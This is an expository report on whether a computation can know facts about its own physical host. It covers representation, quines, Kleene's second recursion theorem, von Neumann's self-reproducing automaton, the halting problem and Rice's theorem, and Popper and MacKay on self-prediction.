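# Can a Process Compute Facts About Its Own Host? Self-Reference and Representation in Computation

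## What the question asks

Every running computation takes place in a physical system, such as a silicon chip or a brain. The computation may or may not be able to work out facts about that system, such as how fast it is, what surrounds it, or what it will do next. It may also do its job well without any internal representation of the system. Several fields have a version of this problem. Computability theory studies what programs can work out about programs, physics studies measuring devices that are part of the system they measure, and control theory studies regulators. Philosophers of mind ask when an inner state is about something, and researchers in agent foundations (the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on) ask how such an agent should reason about itself.

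When a laptop runs a program that alphabetizes a list of words, the *process* is the computation as the laptop carries it out. The program text is separate, and stays on the disk whether or not anyone runs it. The *host* is the physical system whose activity carries out the process, here the processor, memory, clock circuit and battery.

A convention connects the two. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a computer that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. Its designers have decided that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. The user sets two stores in the hardware to the voltages for 01 and 10, the voltages change according to the physics of the device, and the user decodes the final voltages as 11. On this account, a device computes when somebody uses its physical behaviour to learn what result an abstract calculation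 would give, a definition that *When does a control system compute?* (2026) adopts. The user (who need not be human or conscious) represents the voltages as numbers. This report addresses a different question, whether the process represents the machine.

There is little doubt about which process a laptop is running, because somebody chose the decoding beforehand. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, point out that brains, cells and turbulent flows come with no such decoding, and that a single system often admits infinitely many. In those cases the investigator partly chooses what to count as the process, and therefore where the process ends and the host begins.

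### Five kinds of fact

The fact closest to the sorting program is its own text, the exact sequence of its instructions. The text is a finite string, and the laptop holds a copy of it in memory, but an ordinary sorting program contains no instruction to read it. The program's present state is the instruction it has reached together with everything in its working memory. This state changes at every step, and any record the process keeps of it takes up memory and is therefore part of the state. The program's future behaviour covers whether the sorting will finish and, if so, after how many steps and with what output.

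The host's speed and material are a different kind of fact. The laptop may carry out a billion steps a second or a thousand, and it may be made of silicon or something else. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how mechanical, electronic and magnetic devices can all carry out the same computation if their parts are organised in the right way. The sorting program's text is identical on all of them. The last kind of fact concerns the host's surroundings, which include the temperature of the room and the person at the keyboard, and can include the rest of the universe.

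A mathematician can study a program's text and present state without considering a physical host. Speed, material and surroundings are physical facts. Future behaviour depends on both kinds of fact, because the text and input determine what a correctly working machine will print, but a flat battery can prevent it from printing anything.

Some questions about these facts are *self-referential queries*, questions put to a process whose correct answer depends on the process that answers them. "What is your program text?" is one, because the correct answer differs from program to program. "What is the melting point of silicon?" is not, even when a silicon chip computes the answer. "Is the processor busy?" is also self-referential, and answering it adds to the processor's load, whereas printing a program's text leaves the text unchanged.

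### Built in, read or inferred

A process can get a fact in three ways. The programmer or the machine's maker may have built the fact in. The process may read it through a channel, which is a part of the host, such as a sensor or a clock, whose state depends on the fact and whose output the process takes in. Or the process may infer it from information it already has.

The temperature of a laptop's processor involves all three. *Temperature measurement in the Intel Core Duo Processor* (Rotem, Hermerding and colleagues, 2007) describes a chip with sensors at its hot spots and a circuit that turns each sensor's signal into a seven-bit number. Software can read a single value for the hottest place on the chip, given as the number of degrees Celsius below the highest permitted temperature, so 0 means that the chip is at the limit. A program that needs the actual temperature must get the limit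 from somewhere else. If someone has built a limit of 100°C into the program, it can infer from a reading of 40 that the temperature is 60°C. The chip also gives a separate temperature for each of its two cores, so a program that reads one core as much hotter than the other could infer which of them is doing the work.

There is no sharp line between reading and inferring. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) notes that sensors on a chip directly measure only local electrical proxies of temperature at a few separate points, and that engineers infer much more from these measurements, including how hot spots come and go. Even the seven-bit number comes from a conversion that relies on the manufacturer's factory calibration. It seems most practical to count whatever reaches the process ready-made through a channel as read, however much conversion happened beforehand.

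The three ways also fail differently. A built-in fact becomes wrong when someone copies the program to a laptop with a different temperature limit. A reading can be inaccurate, and an inference carries over any errors in its premises.

### Varying with a fact without representing it

The sorting program uses none of this machinery, but its activity still leaves many physical traces in its host. Rotem and colleagues ran different workloads and found that the hot spot moved. Heavy floating-point arithmetic heats the region around the floating-point unit, and other work heats other regions. An engineer with the right instruments could therefore learn about the load from the chip's temperature. The sorting process computes neither quantity. None of its instructions takes a temperature as input, and the chip's temperature does not affect the order of the list.

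A chip's temperature tracks its load, but whether the chip thereby computes its load depends on what counts as physical computation. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 degrees, and someone labels these temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. On the simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a system computes whenever its states can be matched in this way to the steps of a computation, so the rock has carried out a repeated logical NOT. Stricter accounts require the match to hold under other conditions too, and the rock fails this test because at temperature T in the evening it might not warm to T+1. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. A rock's state does carry the consequences of the forces on it, but computing requires a physical organisation in which some features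 serve as the abstract states and some physical processes preserve the transitions between them. A chip's voltages are organised in this way, but its temperature in the sorting example is a by-product.

Representation has its own requirements. On the view that Martínez (2025) reports in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, a representation needs a consumer, a mechanism that uses it. Martínez gives the example of tree rings. Their number varies with the tree's age, so a forester can use them to work out how old the tree is, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A theory of representation must also allow for error. Martínez shows why with a toy theory that nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever caused it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state. On the toy theory, that state would mean "a red wall,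 or a white wall under a red lamp", so it could never be mistaken.

As a working definition, a *representation* is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it, so the state can be wrong. The thing it stands for is its *referent*. The relation runs one way, so a temperature does not represent the number that represents it.

A second program on the laptop might use a temperature value to set the fan speed. The number in that program's memory refers to the temperature of the hottest spot on the chip, and unlike the heat itself, it can be wrong. Earlier laptop processors had a single sensing diode, which design constraints kept away from the hottest spot, and according to Rotem and colleagues a gap as large as 10°C between the two was not rare. With a gap that large, a fan program that treats the diode's value as the peak temperature is wrong by 10°C.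 Philosophers disagree about how much use is enough to make a state a representation, and whether the steam governor, discussed later, contains one depends on the answer.

### Turing machines and programs as text

Proofs about what a process can compute need an exact definition of computation. The usual one comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. For each pair of internal state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which internal state to enter.

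The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a tiny example, a machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. It starts in state q1 on an empty tape, where a blank square counts as 0, and only two of its rules ever apply:

| Internal state | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |

Turing calls the scanned symbol the only one of which the machine is "directly aware", so it is the machine's single channel in the sense used above. A symbol scanned earlier can still affect the next step, but only through its effects on the internal state, the position of the scanned square, or the symbols the machine has written on the tape. Turing's machines write rough notes on the tape to "assist the memory".

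The present state of the whole machine also has an exact meaning. Turing called it the *complete configuration*, which consists of the contents of the tape, the position of the scanned square and the internal state. After three steps, the example machine has 010 on its tape, scans the fourth square and is in q2. The internal state alone is not enough to describe the whole, since q2 recurs every second step.

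The Turing machine model idealises a computer by giving it an endless tape and unlimited time. A proof that no Turing machine can do a task therefore applies to every laptop too. But a task that some Turing machine can do may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can compute.

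A machine's table of rules can itself be written in symbols. Turing coded each internal state as the letter D followed by as many A's as its number, and each symbol as D followed by C's, with none for a blank. The first rule in the table, q1 0 0 R q2, becomes DADDRDAA. Replacing A, C, D and R with the digits 1, 2, 3 and 5 turns it into 31335311. Joined with separators, the rules of a machine form one long number, from which anyone can recover the machine. Since a program can be written as a number, a machine that operates on numbers can operate on programs.

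Turing's *universal machine* uses this to carry out any program given to it as text. One part of its tape holds another machine's coded rules, and the rest holds a running record of that machine's complete configurations. The universal machine finds the internal state and scanned symbol in the latest record, compares the pair with the beginning of each rule until one matches, and copies out the next configuration with the change that the rule prescribes. If the tape holds the example machine's rules and the latest record is "010, state q2", the second rule matches and the next record is "0101, state q1". The whole procedure consists of finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters.

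A *guest* is a process that another program runs by imitating a machine for it. For example, an old arcade game can run inside an emulator on the laptop. The arcade machine exists there only as a record in the emulator's memory, and the laptop hosts both the game and the emulator. A laptop can run such an emulator because, within the limits of its time and memory, it is a universal machine.

The universal machine's tape holds both rules and data in the same alphabet, so someone can give a machine its own description as input. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and a program can then be given this problem about itself.

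### Running and acting well

The nine cases that follow raise two questions. The first is what a process can compute about its host. Printing something true is not enough. A program that only prints "I run on silicon" is right on nearly every laptop, but it would print the same words on a machine made of brass gears. The same objection ruled out the rock, where nothing would have been different had the facts been different. So in each case it matters which of the five kinds of fact is involved, how the process gets it, and whether the output would change if the fact did.

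The other question is whether a process must represent its host, either to run at all or to act well. Philosophers disagree about whether running a computation requires representation of any kind. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Piccinini (2015), in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, counters that a computer can alphabetize meaningless strings of letters, and that a Turing machine can manipulate meaningless symbols in meaningless ways. These are strong counterexamples to the slogan. But even if Fodor is right, it follows only that a process must represent something, which need not be the chip it runs on.

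Acting well demands more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete and accurate model of it in her mind. She is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, and her choice of action is another fact about it. An agent in Emmy's position is called an *embedded agent*.

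The fan program is like a very simple version of Emmy, because running it helps heat the chip it is meant to cool. It can execute every instruction correctly and still fail at its job by letting the chip overheat.

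## A program that contains its own text

A program's own text looks like the easiest of the five kinds of fact to get, since the laptop already holds a copy of it. A program that is allowed to open files can read that copy. The problem is harder if the program can't open files and must get the text from what it already contains. A natural objection is that this is impossible, because a program that contained its own text would also have to contain the copy, and the copy would have to contain another. The computer scientist John Case, in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, pictures this as a machine M that contains a model of M, which contains a model of that model, and so on without end, so that M would be infinite and therefore not a machine.

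A program can't contain a literal copy of its whole text as one of its parts, because a part of a finite string is shorter than the whole, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. But it doesn't need one if it contains enough information to work the text out.

### One string, used twice

The following line of Python, slightly simplified from one that Zhang and colleagues give, prints itself exactly:

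```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine. This one has two instructions, separated by the semicolon after the closing quotation mark. The opening instruction stores the 21 characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The print instruction then works out `s % s`, which tells Python to treat `s` as a template and to fill the gap in it with `s`. The code `%r` marks the gap, and the code `%%` stands for a single per cent sign. Python goes through the template from left to right:

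| Part of the template | What Python does | Text produced |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | copies it | `s = ` |
| `%r` | inserts all of `s`, in quotation marks | `'s = %r; print(s %% s)'` |
| `; print(s ` | copies it | `; print(s ` |
| `%%` | writes one per cent sign | `%` |
| ` s)` | copies it | ` s)` |

Joined together, the pieces in the right-hand column are the 41 characters of the program.

Python uses the string both as a template for what to print and as the data that fills the template's gap. When Python fills the gap, it copies the string without acting on the codes inside it. The quoted string has only the two characters `%r` where a copy of itself would have to go, so there is no infinite regress of copies.

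### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The trick depends neither on Python nor on printing. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that whatever a program can do with a text, some program can do with its own. According to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved the result without any fanfare in the last two lines of a section of a short note. In its most usable form it reads:

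*For any computable function g(x, y) there is a program e that, on any input y, computes g(e, y).*

Here x stands for a program text and y for an ordinary input. The function g can be any task that some program can carry out on a text and an input. The program e carries out this task with its own text in place of x. If g has no value for some input, e never finishes on that input.

The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem. In the case that matters here, it provides a mechanical procedure S for fixing one input of a program. S takes the text of a program p with two inputs, together with a value a for one of them, and produces the text of a program that needs only the other input. If p multiplies two numbers, for example, S(p, 3) is the text of a program that triples a number. Writing run(p, a, y) for the output of p on inputs a and y, the theorem is:

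```
run(S(p, a), y) = run(p, a, y)
```

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) shows how simple S can be. If p begins by reading two inputs called q and d, S deletes q from the list of inputs and adds an instruction that sets q to a. S edits the text of p without running it, so S always finishes.

The proof has three steps.

1. Define a new task, h(x, y) = g(S(x, x), y). This means taking a program text x, fixing the first input of x to be x itself, and applying g to the resulting text. Both g and S are computable, so h is computable too, and some program p computes it.
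2. Let e be S(p, p), which is the program p with its first input fixed to be the text of p.
3. Run e on any input y:

```
run(e, y) = run(S(p, p), y)    because e is S(p, p)
          = run(p, p, y)       by the s-m-n theorem
          = g(S(p, p), y)      because p computes h
          = g(e, y)            because e is S(p, p)
```

The text of p has the same role here as the string in the Python program, and S(p, p) corresponds to `s % s`. Jones writes e out in full. The program first stores the text of p in a variable, then applies S with that text as both program and input. The variable now holds the complete text of e, including the instructions that just produced it. The instructions for g follow. The program needs no loop or test to get its own text.

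The proof is so short that it can look like a trick. Moschovakis reports that some of Kleene's students asked how he had found it. Kleene replied, perhaps as a joke, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem.

Another version of the theorem says that if a computable rule f turns every program text into a program text, then f has a *fixed point*, which is a program n that behaves exactly like f(n), although the two texts may differ. This follows from the version above when g(x, y) is the result of running f(x) on y, because e then does whatever f(e) does.

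### What a program can compute from its text

Different choices of g give programs that answer different questions about themselves. If g(x, y) is the number of characters in x, then e computes its own length. In Python, a small change to the self-printing program is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

This program prints 51, which is its length. It builds its full text in memory but never displays it. If g(x, y) is instead the character at position y in x, the program takes a position as input and prints the character at that position in its own text. Another choice of g makes the program print 1 when its input is its own text and 0 for every other input.

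Case shows how much a short program can do when it uses its own length. In one example, a program e accepts a whole number if the number is no larger than 2 to the power of e's length in bits. If e is 1,000 bits long, it accepts every number from 0 to 2^1000 and rejects the rest. This set is finite, but a table of its members would not fit inside e. Case proves the same result with any computable function in place of the power of 2, however fast the function grows.

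A program can also compute the result of its own first n steps. It uses a function g(x, n), which runs the text x on a universal machine for n steps and returns the resulting configuration. Zhang and colleagues note that the mathematician Cutland called such a program "introspection". The simulation always ends because the number of steps is limited. But a step-by-step simulation normally takes longer than the steps it imitates, so by the time the process works out its state at step n, it is already past step n. Working out its later behaviour is harder, and becomes impossible in the next case.

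Kleene's program gets its own text partly from the built-in text of p and partly by inference. A programming language can also supply the text directly. Jones describes a language to which Amtoft and colleagues added a symbol, an asterisk, whose value is the text of the running program. This was easy to add because an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) always has that text. The addition had a practical purpose, because a program that has its own text can call itself. For example, it can compute the product of the numbers from 1 to n by running its own text on n − 1 and multiplying the result by n. This took linear time with the asterisk but exponential time with Kleene's construction, because there the interpreter ended up interpreting itself through n levels.

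The two methods also respond differently to a change in the text. If someone adds a comment, which Python ignores, to the end of the program that prints its length, the program becomes longer than 51 characters but still prints 51. A program that read its text through the asterisk would get the new length. The theorem guarantees a correct answer only for e exactly as the proof constructs it. The text formed in memory counts as a representation because the program uses it and it can be wrong.

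### Von Neumann's automaton

About a decade after Kleene's note, the mathematician John von Neumann used a description twice, as Kleene had, to solve a problem about physical machines. In lectures he gave in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. Living organisms reproduce themselves, but von Neumann wanted an example whose workings he knew completely. The difficulty was that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so one would expect the builder to be more complicated than what it builds.

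Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine floats among an unlimited supply of parts and has three units. The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X, using up the description in the process. The copier, B, turns one description into two identical ones. The controller, C, runs B and then A, attaches the remaining description to the new machine, and releases both. If the combined machine A+B+C is given a description of itself, B turns that description into two, A uses one to build a new A+B+C, and C attaches the other to the new machine, which can then repeat the process. The parent has no description left, but it could keep one if B made three copies instead of two.

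*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says the design avoids an infinite regress by using the description in two ways. The constructor interprets it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Pesavento explains his implementation of the design the same way in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The description covers A, B and C but not itself, just as the Python string has a gap where its own copy would go.

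The machine works from a description because a description is a linear chain, which makes it easier to copy than a machine. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been listed. Von Neumann also answered the suspicion that his argument was circular by noting that he had defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A+B+C as the X. Kleene's proof follows the same order, since p is complete before S builds p's text into p.

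The description can also be wrong about the machine that carries it. If a random change alters only the description, the machine builds a modified version of itself. If the change affects an extra unit D that plays no part in reproduction, the offspring can still reproduce and pass on the altered D, which von Neumann compared to an inheritable mutation.

### A copy outside the machine

Case reads Kleene's theorem as a result about self-knowledge. He imagines a robot with a transparent front, standing before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its entire mechanism in the mirror, copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal, and can then use the copy in any computation. *Machine Self-Reference*, a page about Case's research, explains that the copy is outside the robot, so the robot can have a complete model of itself without a regress. A program without a mirror can make the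 copy by a process resembling the self-replication of a single-celled organism. Case calls the copy a low-level self-model, like a wiring diagram. Higher-level facts might be provable from it in a strong enough mathematical theory, for example that the machine computes a function whose values always increase.

The mirror makes the idea easy to picture, but it gives the robot a channel of information about itself that Kleene's program lacks. If someone rewired the robot, its reflection would change and it would copy the new wiring. The program's copy of itself is only as accurate as the text that somebody built into it. In this respect, the robot is closer to a program that uses the asterisk.

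In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) draws the stronger conclusion that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself. He takes a rule that turns each number y into a program that ignores its input and prints y. By the fixed-point version of the theorem, some program n behaves like the program that prints n, so it prints its own description whatever its input. He adds that a complete theory does not let the system predict everything it will do, and that working out such a theory from observations is a separate problem with no general solution.

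The proof is sound and shows that one specially constructed program can print its own description. This supports the phrase "complete theory of itself" only if the system is just the program. The description does not cover the battery or processor of a laptop running the program. A theory that covered the hardware would have to include the host's physics. David Wolpert's use of Kleene's theorem, discussed later, concerns a computer that simulates its entire universe.

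### Text and state

The robot's writing board is outside the robot, but an ordinary program has only the host's memory to write on. The copy it makes is therefore outside its text but inside its present state. The old objection applies again to a complete record of that state, because a memory of a million bits cannot hold a literal record of all its bits and anything else. Some states have shorter descriptions, such as "all zeros" for a blank memory of any size, but most have no description much shorter than themselves. A process can also save a snapshot of its memory, but saving it changes the memory, so the snapshot describes a past state. If the process receives no outside input, it can recompute its past states from its text and its starting state.

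Some people conclude that a self-printing program represents very little of itself, because it prints its source code but not the contents of the processor's registers (the small stores that hold the values in use), the contents of main memory, or the voltages in the circuits. Others reply that this objection applies to every self-description. A list of voltages leaves out the electrons, and a list of electrons leaves out the quarks in the atomic nuclei. Every description stops at some level, and if that level is well understood, a finer one may add little.

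The reply is right that stopping at some level is not in itself a defect, but the level has to suit the question. A program's text is enough to determine its length. But if the text specifies only how artificial neurons work and learn, explaining why a trained network mistook one picture for another also requires the connection strengths that training left in memory. A program can often read such values with ordinary instructions, since they are in its working memory. To measure a voltage, it needs a sensor, like those that measure a chip's temperature.

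Kleene's theorem does not remove the need for a sensor. A program that uses only its own text computes the same result on every host that runs it correctly, so a process needs another source of information to learn about its host's speed, material or surroundings.

The difference between text and state also matters when Zhang and colleagues try to apply the theorem to language models. They construct a program that recovers its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. They prove that a series of such modifications can produce any program text, and that no procedure can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. These results rest on strong assumptions, chiefly that the program can recover its complete text and that its evaluation and modification procedures always finish. The first proof also uses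 an evaluator that accepts every change, so it gives no reason to expect the program to improve. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. They therefore present their view that current models lack full introspection as a judgement about how these models are built, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

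## A program asked what it will do

A program that can compute its own text can also run that text on a universal machine. Three short programs show how a program can fail when it tries to predict its own output this way. In each, `my_text` is the program's own text, obtained by Kleene's construction, and `run` executes a program text and returns what it prints.

```
program LOOP:
    answer = run(my_text)
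    print answer
```

LOOP begins by running a copy of itself, which begins by running another copy, and so on, so no copy ever reaches its print instruction. On a laptop, each copy takes up some memory, so the program would eventually crash, but on a Turing machine's endless tape it would run forever, which is called *non-termination*. Anyone who reads LOOP's text can correctly predict that it prints nothing, but LOOP never finishes computing that prediction.

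The other two programs get their prediction from a separate procedure, `PREDICT`, which takes a program text and always finishes with the answer 0 or 1.

```
program CONTRARY:
    guess = PREDICT(my_text)
    if guess is 1: print 0
    else: print 1
```

If `PREDICT` returns 1, CONTRARY prints 0, and if it returns 0, CONTRARY prints 1. No answer is correct, and this is the *paradox*. Nothing strange happens when the program runs, since it prints one digit and stops. The only thing that has to go is the claim that `PREDICT` is right about every program. (Randomized answers can sometimes escape the paradox, as a later case shows.)

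```
program COMPLIANT:
    guess = PREDICT(my_text)
    print guess
```

Here `PREDICT` is correct whether it returns 0 or 1. This is *underdetermination*, because requiring a correct prediction doesn't determine which value to return. COMPLIANT is still deterministic, and its output depends on the code of `PREDICT`. But if `PREDICT` runs COMPLIANT to find the answer, that copy calls `PREDICT` again, causing the same regress as in LOOP.

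CONTRARY and COMPLIANT each apply a rule to the prediction. A correct prediction is possible only if the rule has a fixed point, an answer that stays correct once it has been given. CONTRARY's rule swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point, while COMPLIANT's rule leaves both answers unchanged, so both are fixed points. Svozil gives a general form of the diagonal argument that requires a rule like CONTRARY's, which changes every possible value.

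Self-reference alone does not make a program's output impossible to predict. Suppose a program takes a prediction of its own output, halves it, adds 5, and prints the result. A prediction of 20 would be wrong because the program would print 15, but a prediction of 10 would be correct. A predictor can find this single correct answer by solving x = x/2 + 5, without running the program.

### The halting theorem

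CONTRARY defeats one predictor on a question about one digit. The same construction shows that no procedure at all can solve the halting problem. The standard proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it, begins by supposing that there is such a procedure. Call it `HALTS(p, x)`. It always finishes, and it answers "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if p runs forever. Somebody could then write this program:

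```
program q, on input p:
    if HALTS(p, p) is "yes": repeat forever
    else: stop
```

The input p is a program text, and q tests whether p would stop if given its own text as input. When q runs on its own text, it runs forever if `HALTS(q, q)` is "yes" and stops at once if it is "no". Either answer is wrong, so no procedure can always answer correctly, and the halting problem is *undecidable*.

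The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text as input. Suppose that it began like this:

| | Input p1 | Input p2 | Input p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program p1 | stops | runs on | stops |
| Program p2 | stops | stops | runs on |
| Program p3 | runs on | runs on | runs on |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right reads "stops, stops, runs on". The program q does the reverse, so its row would begin "runs on, runs on, stops". It differs from p1 in the first column, p2 in the second, p3 in the third, and so on for every row. But the table has a row for every program, so q cannot be a program. Everything in q except `HALTS` is easy to write, so `HALTS` must be the part that cannot exist.

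The proof also shows how to build a program on which any given real checker fails. Suppose a halting checker that is never wrong but sometimes fails to answer replaces `HALTS` in q. Either answer about q running on its own text would be wrong, so the checker never answers, and q runs forever without getting past its opening line. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that q will not stop and could add that fact to the checker, but the improved checker would fail on a new q built from it. Each checker therefore fails on a program built from that checker, though another checker or a person may be able to tell whether the same program halts.

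Allowing some mistakes does not remove the limit. According to work on approximate solutions cited by the physicist Seth Lloyd in *A Turing test for free will* (2012), any given algorithm must fail some fraction of the time, although better algorithms can fail less often.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the halting theorem, though textbooks usually credit the theorem to it. Turing's machines are meant to print digits forever, and the word "halt" does not appear. Kleene gave the argument in a 1952 book, and the logician Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that no machine can determine whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print the symbol 0. The question about 0 is very close to the halting problem, since a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before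 it stops. Hamkins and Nenu therefore think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem.

Turing's own proof depends on the kind of failure found in LOOP. He knew the shorter proof that reverses the diagonal, but he worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He instead supposed that some machine could test whether any machine prints digits forever. He used this test to design a machine H, which goes through all machines in order. When H finds the nth machine that passes, it computes that machine's first n digits and prints the nth.

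Each of these tasks is finite, so H prints digits forever and must itself pass the test. Suppose H is the nth machine to pass. When H reaches its own description, it has to compute its own first n digits and print the nth. It can compute the first n − 1, but the instruction for the nth amounts to "find the digit that H prints here, and print it", and H never finds it. H therefore stops printing, which contradicts the result of the test. H only has to copy its own next digit, not reverse it. Any digit would be consistent with that instruction, but the instruction gives H no way to get one.

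### Rice's theorem

Whether a program will halt is one of many questions about future behaviour that no procedure can answer for every program. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, which concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, it gives for each input.

*Let P be a property that some programs have and others lack, and suppose that any two programs that compute the same function either both have P or both lack it. Then no program can decide, for every program text, whether that program has P.*

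With Kleene's theorem, the proof is a version of CONTRARY. Suppose that a procedure `DECIDE` could do the job. Choose a program a that has P and a program b that lacks it, and write:

```
program e, on input y:
    if DECIDE(my_text) is "has P": print run(b, y)
    else: print run(a, y)
```

If `DECIDE` classifies e as having P, then e computes the same function as b, so e lacks P. If `DECIDE` classifies e as lacking P, then e computes the same function as a, so e has P. Either way, `DECIDE` is wrong about e.

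Rice's theorem covers the questions "Does this program print 0 for at least one input?" and "Does this program put every list into alphabetical order?" It does not cover "Does this program stop within 1,000 steps on the input 5?", because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Running the program for 1,000 steps answers that question. But some questions outside the theorem are still undecidable. For example, whether a program will ever reach the last instruction in its text depends on how the text is laid out, so the theorem does not apply, but a general method for answering this question would also solve the halting problem.

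Neither theorem rules out knowledge about a particular program. A programmer can prove that a particular sorting program works, and a program that prints "I will stop" and then stops prints a true prediction about itself. But that prediction is a built-in fact, like "I run on silicon". If somebody added an endless loop after the print instruction, the program would print the same words, and they would be false.

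### What a program can still find out

Undecidability comes from questions with no time limit. A program can still learn its state after n steps by simulating them. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, illustrates the difference with a simulation of an immortal person. Someone who wants to know whether the person will ever take up smoking can simulate the next 50 years, then 1,000, then a million. Each simulation shows whether the person starts within that period, but if the person never smokes, no simulation is long enough to establish that.

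A program like CONTRARY can't turn this kind of prediction into a paradox by computing its state at step n and then choosing a different state for that step, because the simulation finishes only after step n.

Some predictions succeed even without a time limit. If a program stops, running it will eventually show this. Hamkins and Nenu add that a repeating loop can also be recognised when it occurs. The hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat. They describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each pair it finds. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are finitely many, the program will eventually print its last digit but keep testing larger numbers without ever repeating an earlier state.

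The halting problem is decidable for a computer with limited memory, because it cannot store ever larger numbers. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2^n possible states, provided the n bits include everything that can affect its next step. If a state recurs, the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. After 2^n steps, it has therefore either stopped or repeated a state.

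With three bits there are eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose that the machine adds 2 at each step, goes back to 0 when it reaches 8, and stops if it is in state 7:

| Starting state | States in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | stops after three steps |
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 | repeats after four steps and never stops |

A checker can get these results by simulating the machine and counting its steps, without looking for repeated states. A machine that stops can't pass through any state twice, so a machine with eight states takes at most seven steps. If it is still running after seven, it will never stop. The checker needs three bits to hold the simulated machine's state and three more to count from 0 to 7, so it needs at least six bits in total. For a machine with n bits, the count needs about n more.

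No machine can use the counting method on the whole of itself. The six-bit checker has 64 states, so checking it would require a count up to 63, which takes six more bits. A counter large enough for the entire memory would fill that memory, leaving no room for the state to be checked. Counting also takes too long when the memory is large. At a billion steps a second, a full count takes about 18 minutes for 40 bits and more than 10^73 years for 300 bits. A laptop has billions of bits, so although its halting problem is decidable in principle, this is of almost no practical help.

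### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

These results concern programs, and applying them to people and physical systems is a further step. The philosopher Karl Popper took this step in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics. According to *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018), Popper was one of the first to apply self-reference to physics, and argued that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. Lloyd describes Popper's suggestion as an appeal to paradoxes like those the logician Kurt Gödel used, in which a statement of arithmetic is true exactly when it has no proof.

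The diagonal argument shows that a general predictor fails on some program. This does not establish Popper's conclusion for every system, because a particular system may be unable to run that program or may never react to a prediction. A program that prints "I will stop" and then stops has correctly predicted part of its behaviour. Popper's conclusion is much more plausible if predicting "perfectly" means describing the system's entire state, including the record of the prediction, but the obstacle is then lack of room, as it was for the program that tries to record its whole memory.

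According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also argued that nobody within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. A simple reason to believe this is that anyone who predicted next year's theorem in full, with its proof, would already have proved it. This reasoning needs no diagonal argument, but it is weaker than it may seem because it doesn't rule out proving the theorem a year early.

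Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, gave a different argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that a woman's brain is deterministic and that an observer works out from its present state what she will choose. If the observer tells her the prediction and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the observer used to make it. The observer might allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But that prediction might be false if she did not believe it. MacKay concluded that she could reject any prediction of her choice without being wrong to do so.

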